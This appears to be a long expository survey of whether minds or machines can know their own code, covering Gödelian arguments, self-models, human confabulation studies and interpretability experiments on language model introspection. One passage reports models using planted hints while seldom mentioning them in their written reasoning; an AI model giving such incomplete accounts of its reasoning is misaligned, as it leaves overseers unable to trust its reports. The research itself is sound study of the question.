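It can be very hard to know whether a theory is consistent. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives the example of Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, added as an axiom. The hypothesis is equivalent to a claim that every number passes a certain mechanical test. If it were false, Peano arithmetic could refute it by checking a number that fails, so the enlarged theory is consistent exactly if the hypothesis is true. The hypothesis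 dates from 1859, and nobody knew whether it was true when Koellner wrote. Anyone who could tell whether any given theory is consistent could settle every conjecture of this form, so Lucas can't simply assume that people have this ability.

Lucas answered that people must assume their own consistency for thought to be possible at all. Even if he is right, that assumption doesn't show whether a particular program is consistent. A person might be sure that she is consistent without knowing whether program number 4,017 is, even if she is that program.

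Lucas also imagined a contest in which a defender of mechanism proposes one machine after another as a model of the mind, and each time Lucas finds a sentence the machine cannot prove. Benacerraf objected that winning would prove little, because the defender is only human and may be unable to design the more complicated machines, and because another machine might find the same unprovable sentences. In a rejoinder, *Satan stultified* (1968), Lucas accepted Benacerraf's point that the argument needs philosophical premises as well as mathematics.

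### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture. Either the human mind can prove more in mathematics than any finite machine, or there are mathematical problems that the human mind can never solve, or both.

Suppose that an idealized mind proves only true statements, and that some machine produces exactly the statements the mind can prove. Then the machine is consistent, and its Gödel sentence G is true, but the machine can't produce G, so the mind can't prove it. The mind can't refute G either, because G is true. So if the mind is a machine, G is a problem the mind can never solve.

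Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no problem is permanently beyond it, but he did not think he could prove either claim. He left open that some finite rule might generate everything people can prove. In that case, people could never know with mathematical certainty that everything the rule produces is correct, since knowing this would let them prove something the rule doesn't generate. The mind would be a machine "unable to completely understand its own functioning", and people would mistake this inability for a sign that their minds have no limits. As Fano and Graziani (2011) point out in *Gödel and the fundamental incompleteness of human self-knowledge*, whether a single theory can contain all mathematical truth is a separate question from whether one can contain everything people can prove, and Gödel's theorem answers only the first.

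He also thought that the existence of unsolvable problems would count against the view that people invent mathematics, because in his view a creator must know everything about its creations. This argument is much less convincing, since programmers create programs without knowing whether those programs will ever stop.

### Benacerraf's argument, step by step

Benacerraf rebuilt Lucas's argument to find out what it does prove. In slightly simplified form, it goes as follows:

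1. A reasoner can prove only true statements, so everything that follows from what she can prove is consistent.
2. She can follow step 1, so she can prove this consistency herself.
3. Suppose there is a machine whose program she can read, and three things are true of it: (a) she can prove that it does basic arithmetic, (b) she can prove that its whole output follows from what she can prove, and (c) it outputs everything that she can prove.
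4. From step 2 and (b), she can prove that the machine's output is consistent.
5. Because she has the program and (a), she can turn this into a formula of arithmetic about that program.
6. By (c), the machine outputs that formula, so it proves its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, it is inconsistent.
7. By (b), its output follows from what she can prove, so that is inconsistent too, which contradicts step 1.

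No machine can therefore satisfy (a), (b) and (c) together. Lucas wanted to reject (c), but rejecting (b) also removes the contradiction. She could be a machine but be unable to prove that it proves only what she can prove. Benacerraf concluded that "if I am a Turing machine, then perhaps I cannot ascertain which one", and that such a machine could not obey Socrates' instruction to know itself.

Step 5 is why she must be able to read the program. If the machine is in a sealed box, she may be able to prove that "the machine in that box" is consistent, but without its program she can't write the formula that the second theorem is about. The limit therefore applies to what she can know about a machine when its description gives its program. Similarly, a theory can prove its own consistency under one description of its proofs but not under another.

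The argument requires that (c) be true, but not that she know it. So the limit also applies to any copy of her. She could take an exact duplicate apart, read every line of its program and still be unable to prove that it outputs only what she can prove.

The same restriction applies to compact and long self-descriptions, because no step of the argument depends on the program's length. A few pages of code are enough to list the theorems of Peano arithmetic, which still can't prove its own consistency. Benacerraf suggests that the reasoner's program might be too complex for her to identify, but the restriction doesn't depend on complexity.

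The conclusion applies to proof and does not rule out other kinds of knowledge. In a 2006 post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, the philosopher Stewart Shapiro noted that a person who can't prove with mathematical certainty that she is a given machine might still have very good inductive evidence for it. A reliable brain scan or the word of the engineers who built her would be such evidence.

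Benacerraf admits in an appendix that steps 1 and 2 are the weakest part of the argument. The problem can be seen with the sentence "I can't prove this sentence". If the reasoner could prove it, it would be true, so she couldn't prove it. Therefore she can't prove it. But this reasoning proves the sentence, so she can. The contradiction assumes that whatever she can prove is true and that she can prove whatever she has just derived. It doesn't involve a machine or either of Gödel's theorems. Benacerraf hoped that the principles would survive in a form good enough to save the argument. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a similar objection to Lucas's original argument, which assumes that people can reason coherently about their own mathematical beliefs.

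### Axioms for knowledge

In the 1980s, the logician William Reinhardt made the debate more rigorous with a theory called epistemic arithmetic. It adds the symbol K, for "the knower knows that", to Peano arithmetic. K attaches to a whole sentence, as "not" does, rather than to the sentence's code number. The fixed-point theorem therefore can't produce a sentence equivalent to "the knower doesn't know this sentence", and Benacerraf's paradox doesn't arise.

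| Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|
| KA, if A is a truth of logic | The knower knows every truth of logic |
| K(A → B) → (KA → KB) | The knower knows whatever follows from what it knows |
| KA → A | Whatever the knower knows is true |
| KA → KKA | If the knower knows something, it knows that it knows it |

The knower also knows all of these axioms, as well as those of arithmetic. In particular, it knows that what it knows is true.

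Reinhardt proved that such a knower can't know its own code. Suppose it knew that its knowledge is exactly the output of machine number e. Then it could reason like this:

1. By the fixed-point theorem, some sentence G is equivalent to "machine e never outputs G".
2. Machine e outputs exactly what the knower knows, so G is equivalent to "the knower doesn't know G".
3. If the knower knew G, G would be true, and so the knower wouldn't know it. Therefore the knower doesn't know G, and G is true.

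The knower knows every premise of this reasoning, so it also knows the conclusion, G. But step 3 shows that it doesn't know G. The number e in step 2 gives the knower a property of code numbers that matches its own knowledge, which brings back the paradox that K was meant to avoid.

The proof depends on two pieces of self-knowledge. Step 2 uses the machine's number, and step 3 uses the principle that whatever the knower knows is true. If either is missing, the contradiction does not follow.

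Reinhardt conjectured that a knower could keep the principle and know that it is some machine, without knowing which. Similarly, a person can know that some lottery ticket will win without knowing which one. Timothy Carlson proved the conjecture in *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis* (2000). The proof is difficult and relies on a detailed analysis of infinite numbers called ordinals.

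Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, gave up the other piece of self-knowledge. For each number n, he wrote down a theory with four parts:

- the axioms of arithmetic and some truths of logic
- the first, second and fourth axioms for knowledge
- for every statement A, the claim that the knower knows A exactly if machine n outputs A
- the claim that the knower knows each of these things

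Given n, a computer can construct a machine that lists all the theory's consequences. For most n, this machine's output differs from machine n's, and the theory's claims about machine n are false. But Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that for some n the two outputs are identical. For that n, the theory is true, and a machine that knows exactly the theory's consequences knows its own code.

Everything this machine knows is true, because it all follows from true axioms, but the machine doesn't know that its knowledge is all true. It meets the conditions of Löb's theorem, so it can know "if I know A, then A is true" only for statements A that it already knows.

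*The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012), an earlier paper by Alexander, explains why this proof is much easier than Carlson's. Most of Carlson's work went into allowing the knower to know its own truthfulness.

Alexander's machine may not deserve to be called self-aware in any interesting sense, because it doesn't discover its code. The claim about machine n is one of the axioms it starts with. In Calude and colleagues' terms, its self-description is passive. The theorem establishes that such a claim can be true, and that a machine can draw consequences from it without contradicting itself.

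### How this fits with quines

The recursion theorem can give any program its own text, which seems to make it easy for the program to know which program it is. But a version of Carlson's machine that has its own text can't know the general claim that this text generates exactly what the machine knows. It could still print the text, count the characters, and even run the text and recognize every statement that comes out as one it knows.

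| What a truthful machine might have | Possible? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Its complete text, as a string of characters | Yes | Kleene |
| Knowledge that it is some machine, and that whatever it knows is true | Yes | Carlson |
| Knowledge of exactly which machine it is, but not that whatever it knows is true | Yes | Alexander |
| Knowledge of exactly which machine it is, and that whatever it knows is true | No | Reinhardt |

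*AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020), also by Alexander, applies this to machines that reproduce. A truthful machine that knows its own code can print a copy of itself, but it can't know that the copy is truthful, because it would then know the same about itself. If a truthful machine working alone builds a different machine, and knows the child's code and that the child is truthful, then the parent must surpass the child on a measure of intelligence based on which ordinals a machine can recognize. Ordinals can't decrease forever, so every such line of descent must end.

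This partly restores the puzzle that von Neumann's self-reproducing machine solved. A machine can build its equal, but on this measure it can't know both its equal's code and that its equal is truthful. The result applies to idealized reasoners, and a real machine could test the machines it builds without proving anything about them.

A machine can know both the code and the truthfulness of another machine, even though it can't know both about itself. In *Self-referential theories* (2020), Alexander constructs families of truthful theories. In terms of machines, each member of a family can know the exact code of every member, including itself, and that all lower-ranked members are truthful. Two members can't each know that the other is truthful. If A knew that B is truthful, and could work out from B's code that B knows A to be truthful, then A could conclude that A is truthful. A would then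 know both its own code and its own truthfulness, which is impossible.

### How much of the debate these results settle

Koellner adds a notion of truth for statements about arithmetic and knowledge to Reinhardt's theory. Gödel's disjunction is provable in the resulting system, so Gödel had some justification for calling it a "mathematically established fact". But Reinhardt had shown that the system is consistent with the claim that the mind is a machine, so no argument from these axioms can prove Lucas's conclusion that it isn't one. Koellner grants Lucas and Penrose every assumption they state, and thinks they may have confused the claim that nobody can know of a particular machine that she is that machine with the claim that nobody is a machine. The first claim is true, but it doesn't imply the second.

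Penrose's 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind* gives a more sophisticated argument, meant to work even for someone who doesn't know which machine she is. David Chalmers's 1995 review, *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, separates this case from the one where she does know. If she knew that a theory F captures her reasoning, and that her reasoning is sound, she would know that F is sound, and Gödel's theorem would apply directly. If she doesn't know that F captures her reasoning, she can still suppose that it does. Under that supposition, she can argue that everything that follows from F and the supposition together is true, and therefore that this combined theory's unprovable sentence G is true. But if F captures all her reasoning, the combined theory should prove G. She concludes that F doesn't capture her reasoning, and she can repeat the argument for any other theory.

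Penrose's argument seems to require a notion of truth that applies to statements about truth itself. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument* (2003), points out that Penrose's premises are inconsistent if this notion is unrestricted. The usual restrictions either block the argument or require further assumptions.

In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Koellner (2018) studies the argument in the system DTK, which allows statements about truth and provability to apply to each other. Gödel's disjunction, that either the mind surpasses every machine or some mathematical problems are permanently beyond the mind, is again provable, but Penrose's argument is invalid. Koellner also proves that DTK can't establish or refute either half of the disjunction, even with stronger principles about what is provable.

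In *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* (2021), Corradini and Galvan defend the two steps that Koellner rejects. In *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System* (2024), they argue that under certain conditions what people can know in mathematics must differ from what any formal theory proves. Even this wouldn't give Lucas what he wanted, since the theory might prove more than people can know, in which case people couldn't determine whether the theory is consistent.

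Koellner doubts that the question makes sense in this form. The knower in these systems knows every truth of logic, and most of those truths contain more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. A real person proves a few theorems in a lifetime and makes mistakes in some of them. Infinitely many programs would produce the same short list, so if she is a machine, she can't tell which one from her theorems alone and would need evidence about how her brain works.

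## What people and neural networks can report about themselves

Few people have seen any evidence about how their own brain works, but nearly everyone can say what they are paying attention to, what they want and why they made a choice. These reports can't come from a complete self-description, because reading through a list of the brain's connections once would take about 46 days, even at the rate the senses take in data.

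A working mind can instead use a self-model, a partial and simplified representation of itself. A phone's battery reading of 40 per cent is a very simple example. The figure leaves out the positions of the lithium ions, but it is enough to judge whether the phone will last the evening. A self-model also has to change whenever the system does. Every extra detail slows these updates, and most would never affect a decision.

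### Minsky's models of models

In *Matter, Mind, and Models* (1965), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky explained how a self-model could mislead its owner. He called an object A* a model of A if an observer can use A* to answer questions about A. A model therefore doesn't have to look like the thing it represents, and it can be good for some questions but useless for others.

A person's model of the world includes a model of herself. She can use this self-model to answer a question about her height. To say what kind of thing she is, she has to describe the self-model in general terms, which requires a model of that model. Minsky thought that people's models of the world have two loosely connected parts, one for physical things and one for goals, meanings and social matters. A person who describes this arrangement will naturally say that she has a body and a mind. This may accurately describe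 how her model is organized but not what she is.

The series of models doesn't have to go on forever, because each model is a summary and can leave itself out. Minsky expected intelligent machines to be "as confused and as stubborn as men" about consciousness and free will, because their convictions, like people's, would come from their self-models.

### Graziano's attention schema

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano has a more specific theory, which Taylor Webb and Graziano (2015) describe in *The Attention Schema Theory*. It starts from the body schema, a constantly updated model of the body's shape and position that helps the brain control movement. Many people who lose an arm can still feel it, probably in part because their body schema still includes the arm.

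Attention is a competition among signals in the brain, in which the winners get more processing and suppress the losers. Graziano proposes that the brain also has a model of this process, the attention schema, which helps to control it. The schema contains roughly what attention is on and what follows from that, such as being able to remember it or respond to it. Because the schema leaves out the neurons and the competition, a person whose reports come from it will say that something inside her, with no obvious physical properties, can take hold of an apple or a thought. Graziano thinks this is what people mean by awareness.

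She may think the schema is complete because it doesn't show what it leaves out. To find the gaps, she would have to compare it with her brain, but looking inward gives her only the schema.

There is some evidence that a model of attention helps to control it. Andrew Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The Attention Schema Theory in a Neural Network Agent*, trained an artificial agent to follow a ball using a small movable window of attention. The agent learned to do this when it had a simple representation of where the window was, and did much worse without one. This doesn't show that human awareness is an attention schema. Critics also object that explaining why people say they are aware doesn't explain why they are aware.

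### Who reads the self-model

A representation seems to need a user. If there is a picture of an apple in the brain, something has to look at it, and that inner observer, which philosophers call a homunculus (little man), would need a picture of its own, and so on. A representation that is its own user could avoid this regress, but it would apparently have to represent both itself and the fact that it represents itself.

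Szangolies (2021), in *Self-Reference, Self-Representation, and the Logic of Intentionality*, borrows a solution from von Neumann's self-reproducing machine, which both interprets and copies its description. In this proposal, a self-copying pattern of brain activity works as a representation:

1. The pattern contains a constructor, a copier and a description of both.
2. Signals from the senses, such as the sight of an apple, change the description.
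3. The constructor builds a new pattern from the changed description, so the new pattern includes information about the apple.
4. The new pattern has access to its own description. It works out which action would achieve a goal, such as getting food, and produces another pattern that causes that action.

The pattern that carries the description also reads it and acts on it, so there is no separate observer. This shows how the regress could stop. Whether brains contain self-copying patterns is an empirical question.

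The main objection is that the proposal doesn't determine what a pattern means. In the original 2015 version, a pattern is about whatever its actions are directed at. A review on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities called this a promising answer to the regress, but objected that too many interpretations remain possible. Szangolies agreed in the comments. Making applesauce requires an apple but also a working stove, so the action alone doesn't make the pattern about the apple. A theory based on causes has a different problem, because an oddly shaped pear might trigger the same pattern. Szangolies suggested combining the two. The pear can trigger the pattern but can't be used to make applesauce, and the stove is necessary for applesauce but doesn't trigger the pattern, so ideally only the apple meets both conditions. He added that this needed more work.

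The original model dealt with meaning and did not include conscious experience. Szangolies added experience in 2020, proposing that the self-referential pattern has access to its own intrinsic properties, as opposed to its structure. One can accept that the design stops the regress and still reject this claim. Szangolies also warns against reading too much into quines, since a program with its own source code "does not thereby acquire knowledge of its own self".

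### People's explanations of their own choices

If people's reports come from a simplified self-model, they should be wrong when the real cause of a choice isn't in the model. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) collected evidence of this in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one study, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but about 12 per cent picked the one on the far left and 40 per cent the one on the far right. None gave position as a reason. When the experimenters asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

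In another study, people memorized pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. On average, pairs like this raised the frequency of the related answer, in this case Tide, from 10 to 20 per cent. Participants usually gave other reasons for their answers, for example that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour using a general theory of why anyone would act that way. In several studies, outsiders who knew only about the situation gave much the same explanations as the participants. If the participants had private knowledge of the causes, they should have done better than the outsiders.

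In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported an effect called choice blindness. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Each person made fifteen choices, and in three of them the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph. Participants noticed 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and 26 per cent on the most generous count. Some gave reasons that could only apply to the face they had rejected. One said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

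The effect occurs with moral opinions as well as faces. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and a colleague secretly reversed two statements in a survey that participants had completed. Of the 160 participants, 69 per cent accepted at least one of the reversed statements as their own view.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) defended introspection in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*. They objected that Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report influences that only an experimenter comparing groups could see. A shopper who looks at the stockings from left to right might truthfully report that the last pair seemed slightly better, but she couldn't know that any pair in that position would have seemed better.

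Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people who think aloud during a task can accurately report what is in their short-term memory, such as the digit they are carrying in a sum. They are much less reliable when they explain later why they did something.

*A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (Claire Petitmengin and colleagues, 2013) is the best experimental reply. They repeated the choice blindness experiment, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants recall the moment of choosing and describe it step by step. Participants then noticed 80 per cent of the swaps, compared with 33 per cent without the interview. So people can recover more about a choice than their first explanation suggests. But the interview may have worked mainly by strengthening their memory of the face, and remembering which face they chose is easier than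 knowing what caused the choice.

### Networks that output their own weights

Researchers can check an artificial network's self-report against its actual weights. *Neural Network Quine* (Oscar Chang and Hod Lipson, 2018) describes a network trained to report its own weights. The network takes a code for the position of one of its weights and outputs that weight's value. Running it on every position produces a list of all the weights that training can adjust.

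Training such a network is awkward because the correct answers are its own weights, which change with every adjustment. Chang and Lipson combined ordinary training with a second step, in which they replaced the weights with the network's own predictions of them. They also had to avoid a trivial solution in which all the weights are zero, because that network describes itself perfectly by outputting zero for every position but is otherwise useless.

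The trained network's outputs were close to its weights but, unlike a quine's output, were not an exact copy. A network trained both to reproduce its weights and to recognize handwritten digits got about 90.4 per cent of the digits right, compared with 96.3 per cent for a network of the same design trained only on digits. As training continued, the combined network tended to get better at recognizing digits and worse at reproducing its weights.

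A network like this doesn't save space, because it needs all its weights to produce the list. It also relies on a fixed table of random numbers to encode the positions, and the list doesn't include that table.

Thomas Gabor and colleagues followed this up in *Self-Replication in Neural Networks* (2019), finding that tiny networks that repeatedly rewrote their own weights tended to collapse to all zeros, while networks that trained on their own weights could settle on nonzero solutions. Later work, such as *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (Pedersen and colleagues, 2025), has moved from exact copies to networks that generate varied offspring.

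### Whether language models know more than an observer

Language models can talk fluently about themselves, but they learned how from text that people wrote. Their explanations have some of the same faults as people's. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), when researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt, models used the hints but mentioned them in their written reasoning in only a minority of cases.

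Researchers can test a language model the way Nisbett and Wilson tested people, by checking whether its reports about itself are more accurate than those of an observer with the same evidence. Philosophers call this advantage privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can notice without watching their own behaviour.

Felix Binder and colleagues (2024) found such an advantage in *Looking Inward*. They trained models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical questions, and trained other models on the same record of behaviour to predict those features. A version of Llama was right about itself 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama only 31.8 per cent of the time. This may not require inspecting internal states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model could simulate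 itself by working out the answer it would give and then describing that answer.

Other tests found no advantage. A model can often tell whether its temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, is high or low. Siyuan Song and colleagues (2025) found that it does so from cues in the text that any reader could use. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song and colleagues also asked 21 models to judge whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgements matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of similar models.

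### Injecting a thought

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed models' internal states and asked the models about the changes. An experimenter can't do this with people, because nobody knows how to insert a chosen concept directly into a brain. Lindsey set four conditions for calling a report introspective:

- The report is accurate.
- It depends on the internal state, so that a different state would lead to a different report. A model that learned in training to call itself a neural network is accurate but doesn't meet this condition.
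- The model doesn't infer the state from text it has already written.
- The model registers the state before putting it into words. A model with a strong impulse to say "love" might complete the sentence "I am thinking about" with that word without having noticed the impulse first.

Lindsey admits that the experiments provide only indirect evidence for the last condition.

As a language model reads text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey found a pattern for "bread" by recording the activations after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activations for other words. Adding this pattern to the activations during another conversation injects the concept without changing the text. In that conversation, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

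An answer counted as a success only if it made sense, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought before mentioning that concept. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time with injections at the most effective layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections also didn't make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions that it normally answered with no. But when Lindsey left the explanation out of the prompt and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

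Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's previous answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the "bread" pattern into the activations before that answer, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. This suggests that the model used its earlier activations as well as the text.

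### Noticing a change without identifying it

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, the Qwen model reported between 3.6 and 53.9 per cent of injections, but it never named the right concept more than 13.9 per cent of the time. Neither model reported an injection when there was none. When Qwen named a wrong concept, the concept was "apple" in 74.8 per cent of cases, whatever had been injected. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view of people, because the model does detect that something is unusual but then makes up what it was.

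The controls indicate that Qwen detected fewer injections than the headline figures suggest. At many layers, Qwen said yes just as often when asked whether a different model had received an injection as when asked about itself. At one of the more reliable settings, it claimed to feel as though it had hands 29 per cent of the time, and agreed 16.3 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the more reliable settings, it said yes to the real question more often than to any of the control questions, so some of the detection there is probably genuine.

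Models may also detect more than they report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces detection in the model Gemma3-27B to two groups of internal features. One promotes "no" as the default answer, and the other responds to injections by suppressing the first. Removing a pattern associated with refusing requests raised the detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues got a similar effect by changing only the prompt. Adding a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised a Qwen model's sensitivity to injections from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, with almost no increase in false alarms.

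### Finding where the change was

A model biased towards saying yes can do well on a yes-or-no question, but the bias won't help it locate a change. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten marked words and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered one of nine sentences and asked the model which one.

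| Task and model | Chance | Right location | Right when nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten words, Qwen3-4B | 10% | 54% | 89% |
| Ten words, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 10% | 44% | 63% |
| Ten words, Gemma-3-12B | 10% | 66% | 88% |
| Nine sentences, OLMo 3 32B, change in the first layer | 11% | 90% | not tested |
| Nine sentences, OLMo 3 32B, change six layers later | 11% | 38% | not tested |

These models clearly have some information about changes that aren't in the text. The figures for the ten-word task somewhat overstate the models' ability, because Zou and colleagues used the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials.

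Rubin and colleagues also show that the task may be easier than it looks. They trained a simple classifier to find the altered sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model's own answers were still no better than guesses. Even on a network with random weights, the classifier was right 37.2 per cent of the time, which is better than chance. An injection therefore leaves a trace that the network's basic design carries forward, and a model could learn to report this trace without any general ability to examine its own processing.

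It is unclear how much the content of the injection matters. Zou and colleagues' models performed below chance when the injected patterns were random but of the same size, which suggests that a change has to be meaningful. But half of Rubin and colleagues' patterns were random, so their best result implies that OLMo located at least 79 per cent of the random ones. Rubin and colleagues altered whole sentences with patterns four times as large as normal activations, which may explain the difference.

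### The case against introspection

Singh and colleagues argue that a model that reports an injection may only be detecting that something is unusual. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt described the model as obsessed with a concept. A model that can detect interference with its activations should be able to tell these trials from real injections. Llama-3.1-70B did well when it only had to separate injections from normal trials, but it performed near chance when it also had to recognize the unusual prompts. Two other models that passed the simpler test also failed the harder one.

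Zou and colleagues reply that noticing an anomaly can count as introspection if the anomaly is internal and the report depends on it. The dispute is partly about what "introspection" means. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents its own states as states. Their example is a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number gets too large. Its report would be accurate and would depend on its internal state, but few people would say that the program introspects. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) recommends checking inside the model whether a decision and the report about it share the same computation, since accurate reports alone can't settle whether the model introspects.

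Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested eight open models with up to 15 billion weights and found no ability to report internal changes. Ferrara altered various internal parts of the models while they worked on ordinary test questions, and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers correctly ranked an altered run above an unaltered one 50.07 per cent of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

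However, the activations contained information about the alterations. Simple classifiers detected them with 75 and 95.8 per cent accuracy in two of the models, and a model trained to detect them correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes the same pattern for injected states associated with pain. These states changed a model's behaviour, and the model could be trained to name them perfectly, but without that training it reported them at most 2.2 percentage points more often than in matched controls.

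The experiments suggest that some models can sometimes report an artificial change to their activations, and that how often they succeed depends heavily on the model, the prompt and the kind of change. This is weak evidence that they can report how they reach an ordinary answer, which is what people usually want to know.

### What the recursion theorem says about language models

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses a much stricter definition, under which a program introspects if it simulates its own text for a fixed number of steps. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such programs exist. The paper then adds a stage that evaluates the simulated run and a stage that rewrites the text, and applies the theorem again to get a program that does all three to itself.

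They prove that a program of this kind can turn itself into any other program through a series of rewrites. They also argue the converse, that if a finite program can work out and carry out any edit to itself without getting a copy of its text from outside, it must contain a description of itself and the means to expand it. Their reason is that one possible edit is to change nothing, and to do that the program has to output its complete text. They also use Rice's theorem to show that no general test can determine whether a rewrite is an improvement.

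The first result shows only that the program can change in any way, and gives no reason to expect it to get better. In the proof, the evaluation stage accepts everything, and the program goes through possible texts one after another until it reaches the right one.

None of these theorems is about language models. Zhang and colleagues review published experiments and conclude that current models have only "quasi-introspection", or fragmentary and unreliable self-knowledge. They suggest several causes. There is no established evidence that models in use can read or change their own weights, a single pass through a model's layers allows only limited computation, and models may simply be imitating how people talk about themselves. They say this conclusion is a judgement about how the models are built and does not follow from Kleene's theorem alone.

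The verdict fits the experiments reasonably well, but the theorems add little support. A model can detect an injected concept without simulating any program, and even a program that simulated itself perfectly might be unable to report anything about the result. Some of the obstacles may also be practical. A large model has far too many weights to read at once, but given the file and suitable tools, it could read them in sections, as von Neumann's machine reads its tape. It would then have access to every number in its own description, but might still be unable to tell what most of them do.

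## When a self-description amounts to self-understanding

People use the word "understand" for several abilities that usually come together, but a self-description can supply some of them without the others.

### Storing, answering, predicting and explaining

Suppose we have the wiring list of the processor in an old games console. A memory stick can store the list but can't use it to answer questions. With a search program, someone can find answers in the list, such as how many transistors (tiny electronic switches) connect to a particular wire, but she may still be unable to predict what will appear on the screen. A simulator can predict that by calculating every voltage step by step. But if the picture freezes when she removes one transistor from the simulation, the simulator doesn't explain why. An engineer could explain that the transistor belongs to the circuit for addition, so every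 calculation that involves adding will go wrong.

In *The Sensory Order* (1952), Friedrich Hayek gives a useful test: an explanation should let us say which elements of a situation a result depends on, and how the result would differ if we changed one of them. The simulator can pass this test by trying one change at a time, but the engineer can often answer for a whole class of changes without trying any.

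Programs can apply the first three abilities to themselves. A quine stores its own text, the character counter answers a question about its text, and Wolpert's laptop calculates its own later state, but none of them explains anything. Explanation is also possible without detailed prediction. In Hayek's example, we may know exactly how waves form on water and still never be able to predict the shape of the next wave at a given spot in the ocean.

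### A chip with no secrets

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether a complete description leads to an explanation. They chose the MOS 6507, the processor of an early Atari games console. The Visual6502 team had dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and worked out how all 3,510 transistors connect. The team's simulator computes the voltage on every wire and is accurate enough to run the original games.

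Engineers already understand this chip. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts needed to carry it out, such as the circuit that adds the contents of two registers. That circuit consists of smaller adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. Most computer science students learn this account, so Jonas and Kording knew what a good answer would look like.

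They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours and counted each switching-on of a transistor as a nerve impulse. Then they applied standard methods from neuroscience:

| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several types, including one that stores digits | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
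| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,560 were necessary for all three games, 1,565 for none, and some for only one | No transistor is specific to a game |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few followed the brightness closely | The five examples shown had no direct role in setting it |
| Averaging the activity in each region | Rhythms resembling brain waves | The rhythms are a by-product of the computation |
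| Checking whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Registers affect the accumulator, which holds results | In Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns follow the clock or the switch between reading and writing | How the chip uses these signals to process information |

Several of these findings are true, but none of them leads to the engineers' account. The removal experiment is the most misleading. The transistors do simple jobs, such as part of an addition, and one game happened to need a particular job when it started up, so the experiment seems to reveal a "Donkey Kong transistor".

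One objection to the experiment is that brains, unlike processors, are analog, do far more in parallel and came about by evolution. Jonas and Kording agree, but point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, since it is small, has one type of part and behaves the same way every time. A better objection is that the games were poor experiments. The simulation covered only the start of each game, and the removals would have been much more informative if the chip had been running a program that repeated a single mathematical operation. Jonas and Kording accept this too, but add that neuroscientists can rarely get an animal to use only one function of its brain. They also used mainly classic methods, and think newer ones might reveal more. So the experiment is good evidence that the methods they used are inadequate, but weak evidence about methods in general.

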